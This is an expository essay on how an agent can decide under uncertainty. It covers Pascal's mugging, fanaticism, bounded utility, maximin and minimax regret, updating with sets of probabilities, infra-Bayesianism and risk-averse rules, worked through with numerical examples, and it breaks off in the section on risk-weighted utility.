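An agent that cannot rule anything out completely seems open to exploitation by anyone who promises or threatens enough. Eliezer Yudkowsky named this problem in a 2007 post, *Pascal's Mugging*, after Blaise Pascal's argument that a chance of infinite reward in heaven justifies belief in God. In Yudkowsky's version, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people if refused. The number 3^^3 is about 7.6 trillion, 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents about 7.6 trillion threes high, and 3^^^^3 is vastly larger again.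 In Bostrom's (2009) *Pascal's mugging*, a mugger promises Pascal an enormous but finite reward the next day, and Pascal hands over his wallet.

The argument for paying has four premises:

1. An agent should choose the option with the highest expected utility.
2. Utility has no upper limit.
3. However large the promised reward, there is some chance that paying will bring it about.
4. As the promise grows, its utility rises so much faster than its probability falls that their product eventually exceeds any given amount.

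A large enough promise therefore makes paying the better choice. Yudkowsky supports the last premise with formal versions of Occam's razor, which measure a hypothesis's complexity by the length of the computer program that describes it. Each extra bit of program halves the prior probability. A hundred extra bits reduce it by a factor of about 10³⁰, but turning a threat against a thousand people into one against 3^^^^3 takes far fewer than 100.

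### Reckless, timid or non-transitive

Giving up expected utility does not solve the problem. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten times as many years but is 0.1% less likely to work, and then repeats the offer.

| Swaps accepted | Years of happy life if the ticket works | Chance that it works |
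|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.998 |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 0.37 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ | less than 10⁻²¹ |

Each swap multiplies the expected number of years by 9.99, and refusing any one of them seems overcautious. But someone who accepts all 50,000 will almost certainly die that night.

Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how to value gambles has at least one of three unattractive properties. Under a timid theory, sometimes no increase in a payoff can make up for a slight drop in its probability. Under a reckless theory, any sure benefit, however great, is worse than an arbitrarily tiny chance of some large enough finite benefit. Under a non-transitive theory, A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

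The proof follows the devil's chain, starting from any sure payoff. If the theory is not timid, a large enough increase in the payoff always compensates for a slight drop in probability. A finite number of such steps can bring the probability down to any level above zero. If the theory is transitive, the last gamble is better than the sure payoff, so the theory is reckless.

*Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024) argues that decision theory is a tool that fails when values are huge, and that people can reasonably set it aside. This may be right, but an agent would still need to know how large a value has to be before the theory fails, and what to use instead.

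### Accepting the fanatical conclusion

*In defence of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) accepts a view close to what Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness. In Wilkinson's main example, a donor can spend $2,000 either to save one life for certain or to fund research with a tiny chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible. Wilkinson argues that funding the research is better, even if its chance of success is one in 10¹⁰⁰.

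Most people find fanaticism absurd, but Wilkinson gives little weight to intuitions about small probabilities. In one experiment, for example, many respondents thought an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. Wilkinson also argues that rejecting fanaticism has stranger consequences than accepting it. Suppose fanaticism is false, so that for some tiny probability ε and some sure gain v, no payoff with probability ε is better than v. If some payoff with probability ε is better than a smaller sure gain, then multiplying all the values by the same number can reverse the ranking, even though the probabilities and the relative sizes of the payoffs stay the same. If no such payoff is better than even the smallest sure gain, there must be two almost identical probabilities such that no payoff at the lower one is better than even a trivial payoff at the higher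 one.

Wilkinson also considers an agent who cares about the total value of all history and is unsure how much good there was in the ancient Indus Valley. For some heavy-tailed probability distributions over that value, adding it to both options makes the risky gamble at least as likely as the safe option to reach any given total, and more likely to reach some. The gamble is then better on almost any theory. Yet an agent who rejects fanaticism would not rank the gamble above the safe option after learning how much good there was in the Indus Valley, whatever the amount. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, also argues that no theory can satisfy the intuitions against fanaticism in full generality.

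Recklessness has its own inconsistencies. The St Petersburg gamble yields 2 units of utility with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on, so its expected utility is infinite. After playing one such gamble, an expected-utility maximiser would trade the result, however good, for a second, independent gamble not yet played. Beckstead and Thomas show that any reckless theory either has this problem or violates the even more basic principle that one option is at least as good as another if its outcome is at least as good whatever happens.

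Wilkinson's arguments are about how to rank gambles whose probabilities are given. An agent that distrusts its estimates has a further reason to resist Wilkinson's conclusion, because its choices would depend on the probabilities it is least able to estimate.

### Bounded utility

If utility has a ceiling U, a benefit with probability p can add at most p · U to an option's expected utility. If the ceiling is 10,000 on the scale used for the four plans, a promise with a one-in-a-million chance of coming true is worth at most 0.01, however much the mugger offers. The agent can still maximise expected utility, and Kosonen (2022) argues in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* that the standard axioms of expected-utility theory already require bounded utility. The function 1 − exp(−aw), which many risk-averse rules use, has such a ceiling.

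The protection depends on how high the ceiling is. If it is a trillion, the same one-in-a-million promise could be worth a million. A low ceiling is hard to justify when the benefit is something like saving lives, since each additional life saved seems to matter as much as the one before. The agent also becomes extremely cautious near the ceiling. Beckstead and Thomas compare two bets on a fair coin. One gives 10¹⁰ years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The other gives 10⁸⁰ years on heads but adds one second to the misery. If 10¹⁰ years is close enough to the ceiling, the agent prefers the first bet.

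How close the agent is to the ceiling can also depend on things it cannot affect. Helping hundreds of millions of people out of poverty might count for almost nothing because life had gone well in distant galaxies. The agent can also still favor some long shots. In a society that is almost certainly close to the ceiling, it might choose an option that helps a few people only if the historical record is a fraud, which is unlikely, over one that helps everyone if the record is true. Resisting Yudkowsky's threat also requires a floor on utility. Beckstead and Thomas find this even harder to accept, because each further year of suffering does not seem less bad than the last.

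### Ignoring small probabilities

Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, proposes treating very small probabilities as zero, regardless of the stakes. This blocks Pascal's mugging without limiting how much an outcome can matter. Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* justifies the practice in a way that suits an agent unsure of its estimates, arguing that evidence is often too coarse to establish a very small probability precisely.

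A probability may be above zero even when the evidence cannot distinguish it from zero. An agent that ignored anything below one in 100,000 would dismiss the one-in-a-million catastrophe in Ord and colleagues' example. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* points out that people routinely insure against risks of about that size. An agent that ignored each of a million independent one-in-a-million risks would be ignoring a 63% chance of at least one disaster.

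A threshold also makes choices depend on how finely the agent divides up the possibilities. In *Deontological decision theory*, Barrington (2022) calls this problem inescapable. An even chance of ten more years of happy life seems well worth having, but the agent could divide it into millions of slightly different lives, each with a probability below the threshold. Beckstead and Thomas consider a modified rule that ignores only the best and worst tails of a gamble, except to break ties. Under this rule, saving 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability just below the threshold is no better than saving one life with a probability just above it.

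Kosonen's main objection is that other people can exploit an agent that ignores small probabilities. Suppose an agent ignores probabilities below 0.001. It prefers a ticket with a 0.002 chance of 10,000, worth 20, to a sure 16. Now suppose the agent holds the ticket, but will receive what it holds only if a fair coin lands heads twice in a row. The ticket's chance of paying out is now 0.0005, which the agent ignores, and the 16 is now a one-in-four chance of 16, worth 4. The agent therefore pays 1 to swap the ticket for the 16. If the coin lands heads twice, it pays another 1 to swap back, so it has paid 2 for the ticket it started with. Otherwise, it has paid 1 for nothing. The agent could avoid the loss by committing to a plan in advance, but it would then sometimes have to act against its current preferences.

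No sensible threshold would affect the extreme plan, because a 12% chance of success is far too large to ignore.

### Priors that fall as the stakes rise

An agent can have an unbounded utility function, count every probability, and still refuse to pay in exchange for an enormous promise, if it considers larger promises sufficiently less credible. Suppose it assigns a probability of at most c/N to someone keeping a promise of N units of utility. The promise then adds at most (c/N) · N = c to the expected value of paying, however large N is, so the agent refuses if paying would reduce its utility by more than c.

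People already reason somewhat like this about money. *Counting on numbers* (Baumann, 2009) notes that Bostrom's Pascal puts the chance of the mugger returning with ten times the wallet's contents at perhaps one in 1,000, but thinks a return of 20,000 livres much less likely. The economist Robin Hanson suggested a more general reason for doubt, which the encyclopedia entry *Pascal's mugging* discusses as a "leverage penalty". If the fate of N people depends on one person, only about one person in N can be in that position, so the prior probability of being that person should be about 1/N.

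Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell applied Bayesian shrinkage to the problem in a 2011 post, *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally*. Shrinkage can reduce very large estimates to almost nothing if their errors grow with their size. If true values have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10, and the error in an estimate V has a standard deviation of V, the adjusted estimate is 100V / (100 + V²). This is 5 for an estimate of 10, about 1 for an estimate of 100, and 0.1 for an estimate of 1,000.

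Such priors can make an agent almost impossible to persuade. If a claim about 10³⁰ people starts with a probability of 10⁻³⁰, evidence that favours it by a trillion to one still leaves the probability at about 10⁻¹⁸. The normal prior is even stricter. It assigns a probability below 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰ to any plan being worth more than 1,000, so an agent that held it would miss a real opportunity of that size even with excellent evidence. Also, not all muggers make outlandish claims. The one in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* asks for a pint and appeals to plausible facts about the long-term future and the tiny chance that an everyday action will affect it.

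The agent may also be wrong about the prior. Suppose it is 99.9% confident that credibility falls as fast as the stakes rise, but gives a 0.1% chance to Yudkowsky's alternative, under which credibility falls much more slowly. Dividing an unlimited expected value by 1,000 leaves it unlimited, so the agent will again pay if the promise is large enough. It could refuse every such promise on these grounds only if it were completely certain of its prior, and Ord and colleagues' argument gives it good reason not to be.

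## Maximin and minimax regret

An agent that cannot justify a prior can instead compare options by how badly each might turn out. Wald developed this approach in the 1930s and 1940s for problems where the experimenter has no probability distribution over the possible states. The agent doesn't have to judge how likely each state is, but it must decide which states to consider, and that decision can strongly affect which option it chooses.

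### Two kinds of worst case

Outcome maximin uses no probabilities. The agent finds the worst outcome that each option could have, and picks the option for which this is best. An option's score is

min over states s of u(a, s)

Expected-value maximin uses a set C of probability distributions that the agent cannot rule out. The agent calculates each option's expected value under every distribution in the set, and picks the option whose lowest expected value is highest. The score is

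min over distributions p in C of Σ p(s) · u(a, s)

Following either rule is equivalent to playing a game against an adversary who sees the agent's choice before responding. Under outcome maximin the adversary picks the state, while under expected-value maximin the adversary picks a distribution from C and the state is then drawn at random from it. If C contains every possible distribution, the adversary can make the worst state certain, so the two rules agree. If C contains only one, expected-value maximin is the same as maximising expected value.

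The rules choose differently among the four plans:

| Plan | Worst outcome | Lowest expected value | Lowest expected value if every chance of success could be as low as 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Routine | −10 | 7 | −2 |
| Ambitious | −40 | 2 | −12 |
| Extreme | −100 | −100 | −100 |

An agent that uses outcome maximin does nothing, because every other plan could cause a loss. It would do nothing even if it knew that the routine plan succeeds 9,999 times in 10,000.

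An agent that uses expected-value maximin takes the routine plan because it has the highest guaranteed expected value. The plan could still fail and lose 10, but its expected value is at least 7 as long as the true chance of success is within the agent's range. This guarantee is the rule's main attraction, and the agent gets it without saying which chances within the range are more likely.

The guarantee depends on which probabilities are in the set. The last column of the table shows that the agent would also do nothing under expected-value maximin if it thought every plan's chance of success could be as low as 0.4. (The extreme plan's range already goes down to 0.) If the agent instead learned that the ambitious plan's chance of success was at least 0.68, rather than 0.60, that plan's lowest expected value would rise to 7.6 and the agent would switch to it. Neither the agent's best estimates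 nor the tops of the ranges affect the choice.

### The axioms behind expected-value maximin

In the 1986 working paper *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, which became a 1989 article, Gilboa and Schmeidler gave expected-value maximin a foundation like the one Savage had given expected utility. They assume the agent can mix options. For example, an even mixture of two bets is a fair coin toss that decides which bet the agent gets.

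Expected utility requires an axiom called independence. If an agent prefers one option to another, it must still prefer it after mixing both with the same third option in the same proportions. Gilboa and Schmeidler replace this with two other axioms:

- **Certainty independence.** Mixing two options with a third never changes which one the agent prefers, provided that the third option is equally good in every state.
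- **Uncertainty aversion.** If the agent is indifferent between two options, it likes any mixture of them at least as much as either one.

Independence is weakened because options can hedge one another. Suppose a prize has a utility of 100, and an urn holds red and black balls, between 40% and 60% of them red. The lowest expected utility of a bet on red is 40, so the agent prefers a lottery with a known 45% chance of the prize. Now suppose each option is mixed evenly with a bet on black. Tossing a fair coin to decide between betting on red and betting on black wins half the time whatever is in the urn, so that mixture is worth 50. The mixture of the lottery and the bet on black is worth only 22.5 + 20 = 42.5 at worst. The agent therefore prefers the mixture that includes the bet on red, a reversal that independence forbids.

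Certainty independence holds because a sure amount cannot hedge anything. If the agent mixes the bet on red evenly with a sure 20, and does the same with the lottery, their values become 30 and 32.5, so the lottery is still better. The example also fits uncertainty aversion, because bets on red and black are each worth 40 alone, but an even mixture of them is worth 50.

The other axioms are close to standard ones. The agent can rank all options without cycles, it never prefers an option that is worse in every state, and its preferences do not jump as the proportions of a mixture change. Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that an agent satisfies all the axioms exactly when it ranks options by their lowest expected utility over some set of distributions. Unless the agent is indifferent between all options, its preferences determine this set uniquely, provided the set is closed and includes every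 average of its members.

An agent of this kind makes the common choices in Ellsberg's urn problems. The rule is the special case of Ellsberg's formula in which the agent has no confidence in its best guess. But the set in the theorem is derived from the agent's choices, just as Savage derived probabilities from choices, so an agent can't use the theorem to decide which set to use. The set may also reflect the agent's pessimism as well as its evidence. An agent that thought the share of red could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, but was only moderately pessimistic, might choose as if the range were 0.4 to 0.6.

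### Harsanyi's objection

Maximin was popular among decision theorists for about a decade after the mid-1940s, but many turned against it after seeing examples of the strange choices it leads to. Harsanyi (1975) gave the best-known example in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*. He was criticising the philosopher John Rawls, who had argued that people would use maximin to choose principles for their society if they did not know their own place in it.

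In Harsanyi's example, someone in New York is offered a dull, badly paid job there and an excellent job in Chicago that requires flying there. Dying in a plane crash on the way to Chicago is worse than having a poor job in New York, so outcome maximin recommends the New York job, however good the Chicago job is and however safe the flight. Someone who followed the rule consistently could never cross a street. Harsanyi thought it extremely irrational to let a possible disaster settle a choice regardless of how small its probability is.

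He accepted that maximin sometimes leads to sensible choices, but argued that this happens only when the chosen option also has the highest expected utility, or close to it.

Expected-value maximin can avoid this result if the set leaves out remote possibilities. Suppose the Chicago job is worth 10 more than the New York job if the flight is safe, and a crash is worth a million less. If every distribution in the set puts the chance of a crash at one in a million or less, the Chicago job is better by at least about 9 in expectation, so the agent takes it. Unlike someone who ignores small probabilities, the agent still treats a crash as possible and rules out only the distributions that give it a higher chance.

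The objection recurs when the agent decides which distributions are remote. Suppose the agent hears an argument that the routine plan's chance of success is only 0.45. If it adds this figure to its set, the plan's lowest expected value drops from 7 to −1 and the agent does nothing. If it leaves the figure out, the argument has no effect. The argument counts fully or not at all, whether the agent finds it 40% or 1% plausible. The agent must also judge how plausible the argument is, which is close to the probability judgment it was trying to avoid. A defender can reply that it is easier to decide whether a possibility is too remote to count than to give it an exact probability. Robust optimisation makes this decision explicit by tuning the size of the set.

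Harsanyi also objected that under maximin a small advantage in the worst case outweighs any advantage elsewhere, and leaving out remote cases does not answer this objection. He imagined a doctor with enough antibiotic for one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy, while the other has terminal cancer and would gain only a few months. Rawls's principle, which ranks social arrangements by how well the worst-off person does, favours the patient with cancer. Similarly, an agent using expected-value maximin would prefer the routine plan, whose expected value is between 7 and 9, to a plan whose expected value is somewhere between 6.9 and 500.

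### Minimax regret

Savage thought it too pessimistic to apply Wald's rule directly to payoffs. He suggested applying it to regret, which is how far an option falls short of the best one available. When the agent has a set of distributions, the regret of option a under distribution p is

regret(a, p) = [highest expected value of any option under p] − [expected value of a under p]

The agent picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. A distribution under which every option does similarly badly has little effect on the choice, because choosing differently would not have helped much.

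If any combination of values within the four plans' ranges is possible, the routine plan's maximum regret is 113, which occurs when it is worth 7 and the extreme plan is worth 120. The extreme plan's maximum regret is 123, which occurs when it is worth −100 and the ambitious plan is worth 23.

| Plan | Largest regret among all four plans | Largest regret without the extreme plan |
|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 120 | 23 |
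| Routine | 113 | 16 |
| Ambitious | 118 | 7 |
| Extreme | 123 | – |

The agent takes the routine plan if all four plans are available, but the ambitious plan if the extreme plan is unavailable. Adding the extreme plan reverses the ranking of two other plans, even though the agent does not choose it. Without the extreme plan, the main danger is missing out on an ambitious plan worth 23. Adding it changes the main danger to missing out on an extreme plan worth 120, and the routine plan has the smaller regret because its lowest value is higher than the ambitious plan's.

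Many decision theorists regard this as a serious fault, since anyone who controls the list of options can steer the agent by adding one it will not take. A defender can reply that regret is supposed to depend on what else the agent could have done. But the agent learns nothing about the other two plans from the extreme one, so it is hard to see why adding it should change which of them is better.

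The rule looks cautious in this example only because the agent has to pick a single plan. Suppose the agent can randomise, taking the extreme plan with probability x and the ambitious plan otherwise. If the extreme plan is worth 120 and the ambitious plan 2, the agent's expected regret is 118 · (1 − x). If the extreme plan is worth −100 and the ambitious plan 23, its expected regret is 123 · x. These are equal, at about 60, when x is 118/241, or about 0.49. No other mixture of the four plans has a smaller maximum expected regret.

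The agent therefore has a 49% chance of taking the extreme plan and a 51% chance of taking the ambitious one. On its own estimates, it has about a 43% chance of losing 100. The expected value of this mixture could be as low as −48, while the routine plan's is at least 7. The smaller regret applies only before the draw. Once the agent has drawn a plan, its largest regret is 118 or 123, depending on the plan. If it then applied the rule again, it would want to ignore the result and draw again.

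An agent that measures regret by outcomes and ignores probabilities would choose the extreme plan outright, without randomising. That plan's largest regret is only 130, when it fails and the ambitious plan would have succeeded. If the extreme plan would have succeeded, the regret is 1,010 for a failed routine plan, 1,040 for a failed ambitious plan and 1,000 for doing nothing. The agent would choose the extreme plan even if its chance of success were one in a billion, so it would have no defence against Pascal's mugger.

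### Judging decisions that rely on point estimates

An agent can also use regret to evaluate a decision procedure before seeing the data. In *Econometrics for Decision Making* (2021), the economist Charles Manski considers agents that produce a single best estimate and act as if it were correct. He argues that they should judge this practice by how well it performs in every state they consider possible, including states their model leaves out.

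Suppose a doctor must choose between an old and a new treatment. The new one is better by an unknown amount μ, which may be negative. A study estimates μ with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 1. If the doctor uses the treatment that looks better, the expected regret is the size of the difference times the chance of picking the wrong treatment:

|μ| · Φ(−|μ|)

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The regret is small when the treatments are almost equally good, because choosing the worse one makes little difference, and when they are very different, because choosing the worse one is unlikely. It peaks at about 0.17, when the difference is about 0.75.

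If the doctor instead switches to the new treatment only when the estimate exceeds 1.64, as in a one-sided test at the 5% level, the largest expected regret is about 0.84. If the doctor always uses the old treatment, expected regret has no upper limit. Acting on the point estimate does well at limiting the largest expected regret, even though selection makes the new treatment look better than it is when the doctor chooses it.

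This conclusion depends on the estimate being unbiased. If the study could be biased by as much as 1 in either direction, the largest expected regret from acting on its estimate triples to about 0.51. To calculate this, the doctor needs a limit on how large the bias could be, but does not need to say how likely it is.

### When evidence widens the range

The usual way for an agent with a set of distributions to learn is to apply Bayes' rule to each distribution and keep all the results. More evidence often narrows the range of probabilities but sometimes widens it. When the range widens whatever the evidence turns out to be, statisticians call this dilation.

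Take the urn with a share of red, r, between 0.4 and 0.6. Someone tosses a fair coin and draws a ball from the urn, out of the agent's sight. The agent holds a bet that pays 100 on heads. It then learns whether the results "match", which means either heads and red or tails and black. Heads and red has a probability of r/2, and tails and black has a probability of (1 − r)/2, so the results match half the time. If they do, the probability of heads is

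(r/2) / (1/2) = r

If they do not match, it is 1 − r. Before the message, the agent knew that the chance of heads was exactly 1/2. After either message, it knows only that the chance is between 0.4 and 0.6, so the bet's lowest expected value falls from 50 to 40.

Suppose the agent can swap the bet for a sure 45 after hearing the message. It now values the bet at 50, so it plans to keep it. But whichever message it hears, it will value the bet at 40 and make the swap. An agent that foresees this will pay up to 5 to avoid hearing the message, even though the message is free and the agent could ignore it. An agent that maximises expected value under a single probability distribution never has a reason to do this in a decision that affects only itself.

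A defender could say that the wider range accurately describes what the agent knows, because the message connects the coin to the urn and the agent does not know whether a match makes heads more or less likely. This may justify the range, but the agent still ends up with 45 when it could have kept something it valued at 50.

### Plans the agent abandons

In *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (2008), a draft of an article published in 2009, Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue that problems like this undermine the claim that Ellsberg's choices are rational. Their examples use an urn like Ellsberg's 90-ball urn, in which a third of the balls are red. If the prize is worth 6, as before, bet III (red or yellow) has a lowest expected value of 2 and bet IV (black or yellow) has an expected value of 4.

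Suppose the agent can either take bet III now for free or pay a fee of 0.5 to learn whether the ball is yellow and then choose between bets III and IV. It plans to pay the fee and take bet IV, which would be worth 3.5 after the fee. If the ball is yellow, both bets win. Otherwise the ball is red or black, and updating each distribution gives a chance of red between 1/3 and 1. Bet III now pays only on red, so its lowest expected value is 2. Bet IV pays only on black, so its lowest expected value is 0, and the agent takes bet III instead.

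The agent has now paid 0.5 for a bet it could have had for nothing, so it is 0.5 worse off whatever the colour of the ball. If it had foreseen this, it would have taken bet III at the start. If it could choose between the bets without learning anything, it would take bet IV, worth 4. It would therefore pay up to 2 to avoid finding out whether the ball is yellow.

People sometimes have good reasons to limit their own future choices, as when a negotiator does it to influence an opponent or a smoker throws away cigarettes to avoid temptation. Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue that an agent avoiding information has no such reason, because the conflict comes entirely from how the agent has chosen to represent its uncertainty. They suggest that people who avoid unknown urns are misapplying a habit that works well elsewhere, where someone offering a bet on unknown odds may have rigged them.

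*Foundations of ambiguity and economic modeling*, a reply to Al-Najjar and Weinstein's article, says that many of their arguments do not apply to more recent models of ambiguity, and that Ellsberg's examples are not the best way to understand why a reasonable agent might take ambiguity into account. In their *Rejoinder* (2009), Al-Najjar and Weinstein acknowledge that Bayesian methods do not explain what makes beliefs reasonable or how agents should form them. Their examples still apply to an agent that uses expected-value maximin and updates each distribution separately, so the agent needs to change either its set of distributions or the way it updates.

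### Rectangular sets

In 2003, the economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider proposed requiring the agent's set of distributions to be rectangular. This means that for any two distributions P and Q in the set, the set also contains the distribution that combines P's probabilities for what the agent will learn with Q's probabilities for what follows from each thing it might learn. An agent with a rectangular set can update each distribution separately without ever wanting to abandon its plan.

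Whether a set is rectangular depends on what the agent will learn. The set for Ellsberg's urn is rectangular if the agent will learn whether the ball is red, because every distribution in the set gives red a chance of 1/3, but not if the agent will learn whether the ball is yellow. Let P be the distribution with no black balls, so the chance that the ball is not yellow is 1/3. Let Q be the distribution with no yellow balls, so the chance of red, given that the ball is not yellow, is 1/3. Combining these two chances gives a distribution in which the chance of red is 1/3 · 1/3 = 1/9. That distribution is not in the set, because the agent knows that a third of the balls are red.

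The agent could make the set rectangular by adding all such combinations. The chance of red could then be anything from 1/9 to 1, despite what the agent knows about the urn. Bet IV loses if the ball is red, so its lowest expected value would fall from 4 to 0, while that of bet III would stay at 2. The agent would therefore prefer bet III from the start. Its choices would be consistent over time, but it would no longer prefer the bet with known odds, which is one of the preferences that sets of probabilities were meant to explain.

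Rectangular sets work best if the agent knows what it will learn and when, and has no firm knowledge that conflicts with the extra distributions. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that a theory of rational choice should also cover cases where these conditions do not hold. Such cases can be ordinary, as when the agent learns that a ball is not yellow.

### Keeping to the plan

The agent could instead choose the best complete plan at the start and carry it out whatever it learns. It would then take bet IV and keep it after learning that the ball is not yellow. In the coin example, it would keep the bet on heads after either message. It would have no reason to pay to avoid information, and it would keep the guarantee that made the plan attractive.

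This makes the agent's choices depend on things that no longer seem relevant. In another of Al-Najjar and Weinstein's examples, the agent wins 6 if it correctly guesses whether the ball is red or black after learning that it is not yellow. Beforehand, it can pay an amount S to win 6 on yellow as well. If it does not pay, its best plan is to guess red, which has a lowest expected value of 2. If it pays, its best plan is to guess black, which has an expected value of 4 − S. So it pays if S is less than 2.

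Now suppose the ball is not yellow. The agent has the same evidence and faces the same choice between red and black, with the same prize, whether or not it paid. Yet it chooses black if it paid and red if it did not. Al-Najjar and Weinstein compare this to the mistake of letting money already spent affect a decision.

Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff proposed a way of updating that keeps the agent to its original plan by dropping any distributions that would make it change its mind. If the agent holds bet IV, for example, it can drop the distributions in which the chance of black is below 1/6. After it learns that the ball is not yellow, the chances of red and black are both at least 1/3, so bets III and IV are each worth 2 at worst and the agent has no reason to switch. But an agent with different payoffs would keep those distributions after seeing the same evidence. So the agent's beliefs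 depend partly on what it stood to win, which Al-Najjar and Weinstein regard as a distortion.

### Infra-Bayesianism

Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning and decision-making by the AI researchers Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who writes as Diffractor. It uses expected-value maximin but changes how the agent updates. Their *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* starts from a kind of misspecification that arises when the environment is far too complex for the agent to model exactly. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe just one feature of the environment, such as every second digit in a sequence being 0, and leave the rest open. The hypothesis is the set of all distributions with that feature. The agent assumes that an adversary, whom they call Murphy, will choose the worst distribution in the set.

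Their example for updating has an agent that sees the result of a fair coin toss and then says "heads" or "tails". The agent is in one of two environments and has no probabilities for which:

- In COPY, it gets 1 if it names the side that the coin shows and 0 otherwise.
- In REVERSE HEADS, it gets 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever it says. If the coin lands heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

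The best plan is to always say "tails". This has an expected reward of 0.5 in COPY and 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS, so the agent is guaranteed an expected reward of at least 0.5. Saying what the coin shows has an expected reward of 1 in COPY but only 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS.

Now suppose the coin lands heads. Ordinary updating leaves both environments in the set, since heads was equally likely in each. Saying "heads" would get the agent 1 or 0, depending on the environment, and so would saying "tails". Both answers have a worst case of 0, so the agent no longer has any reason to follow its plan.

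An infra-Bayesian agent also keeps track of the reward it expected from the result that did not happen. Since it would have said "tails" if the coin had landed tails, that half of the plan contributed 0.5 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. The agent adds these amounts to what it expects from the half in which the coin lands heads:

| What the agent says after heads | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
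|---|---|---|---|
| "Heads" | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "Tails" | 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 | 0.5 |

It says "tails", as it planned to. In general, each member of an infra-Bayesian agent's set is a pair (m, b). The first part, m, gives weights to the outcomes that are still possible, and these need not add up to 1. The second part, b, is the expected utility from outcomes that the evidence has ruled out. The agent picks the option with the highest value of

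min over pairs (m, b) of [ Σ m(x) · u(x) + b ]

where x ranges over the outcomes that are still possible under that option.

The same method works for Ellsberg's urn. Let β be the chance of black, so the chance of yellow is 2/3 − β. Bets III and IV both pay 6 on yellow, which contributes 4 − 6β to each bet's score. After the agent learns that the ball is not yellow, bet III has a score of 2 + (4 − 6β), which could be as low as 2. Bet IV has a score of 6β + (4 − 6β) = 4, whatever β is. The agent therefore keeps bet IV without dropping any distributions or adding implausible ones.

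This version of updating is still open to the objection about irrelevant payoffs. If neither bet had paid anything on yellow, the agent would have chosen red after seeing the same evidence. The agent has to know its utilities before it can update, and remember what it would have done if things had gone differently. Al-Najjar and Weinstein would count this as letting tastes influence beliefs. But an agent that wants a guarantee has a good reason to update this way, because the guarantee covers the whole plan. If the agent forgets how much of the guarantee came from the other outcomes, it can no longer tell which choice preserves it.

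## Risk-averse rules

Risk-averse rules use a single set of probabilities, as expected-value maximisation does, but give bad outcomes more influence. An agent can value each additional gain less than the one before, consider only an option's worst outcomes, give less weight to its better outcomes, or judge it by one chosen point in its range of outcomes. Any of these can lead an agent to reject the extreme plan, because the plan has an 88% chance of losing 100 by the agent's own estimate. They give much less protection when that estimate understates the danger.

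### Concave utility

An agent with concave utility values each extra unit of a resource less than the one before. It therefore values a gamble at less than its average payoff. A gamble's certainty equivalent is the sure amount that the agent values as highly as the gamble.

A common choice is constant absolute risk aversion, or CARA. The utility of wealth w is 1 − exp(−aw), where a larger a means stronger risk aversion. The certainty equivalent of a gamble with payoff X is

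CE(X) = −(1/a) · ln E[ exp(−aX) ]

where E is the average over outcomes. Suppose a is 0.01 per dollar and the gamble is an even chance of $100 or nothing. The average in brackets is 0.5 · e⁻¹ + 0.5 = 0.684, so the certainty equivalent is about $38. The agent would rather have a sure $40 than the gamble, but would rather have the gamble than a sure $37. Extra wealth multiplies every exponential by the same factor and so never changes a choice.

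For small gambles, the certainty equivalent is roughly the expected value minus a/2 times the variance. The payoffs in the four plans are now amounts of a resource. For the ambitious plan at a = 0.01, the average of e^(−a × payoff) is 0.8 · e⁻⁰·³ + 0.2 · e⁰·⁴ = 0.891, which gives a certainty equivalent of 11.5. The certainty equivalent is 7.8 for the routine plan and −87 for the extreme plan, so the agent takes the ambitious plan. At a = 0.02, the certainty equivalents are 6.2 for the ambitious plan, 7.6 for the routine plan and −94 for the extreme plan, so the agent switches to the routine plan.

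The agent's choice changes over a wide range of values of *a*. It takes the extreme plan if *a* is below about 0.0003, the ambitious plan from there to about 0.017, and the routine plan from there to about 0.22, and it does nothing if *a* is higher.

### Averaging the worst cases

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average outcome in the worst given fraction of cases. Banks and insurers use it to measure exposure to large losses. If β is the fraction and Q_t(X) is the outcome that X falls at or below with probability t, then

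CVaR_β(X) = (1/β) · ∫₀^β Q_t(X) dt

For β = 0.5, the worst half of the ambitious plan's cases contains all of its failures (20% of cases) and enough successes to fill the other 30%. The average over this half is (0.2 · (−40) + 0.3 · 30) / 0.5 = 2. The routine plan's worst half averages 6, so an agent that maximises CVaR takes the routine plan. The agent does nothing if β is below 0.2, and it takes the ambitious plan if β is between 0.6 and about 0.98. At β = 1, CVaR is the expected value and the agent takes the extreme plan.

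### Risk-weighted utility

Lara Buchak's *Risk and Rationality* (2013) defends a rule that leaves utilities alone and transforms probabilities. The agent starts from an option's worst outcome, then adds each possible improvement on it, weighted by a function r of the chance of doing at least that well. With utilities ordered from the worst, u₁, to the best, the score is

u₁ + Σ r( P(u ≥ uᵢ) ) · (uᵢ − uᵢ₋₁)

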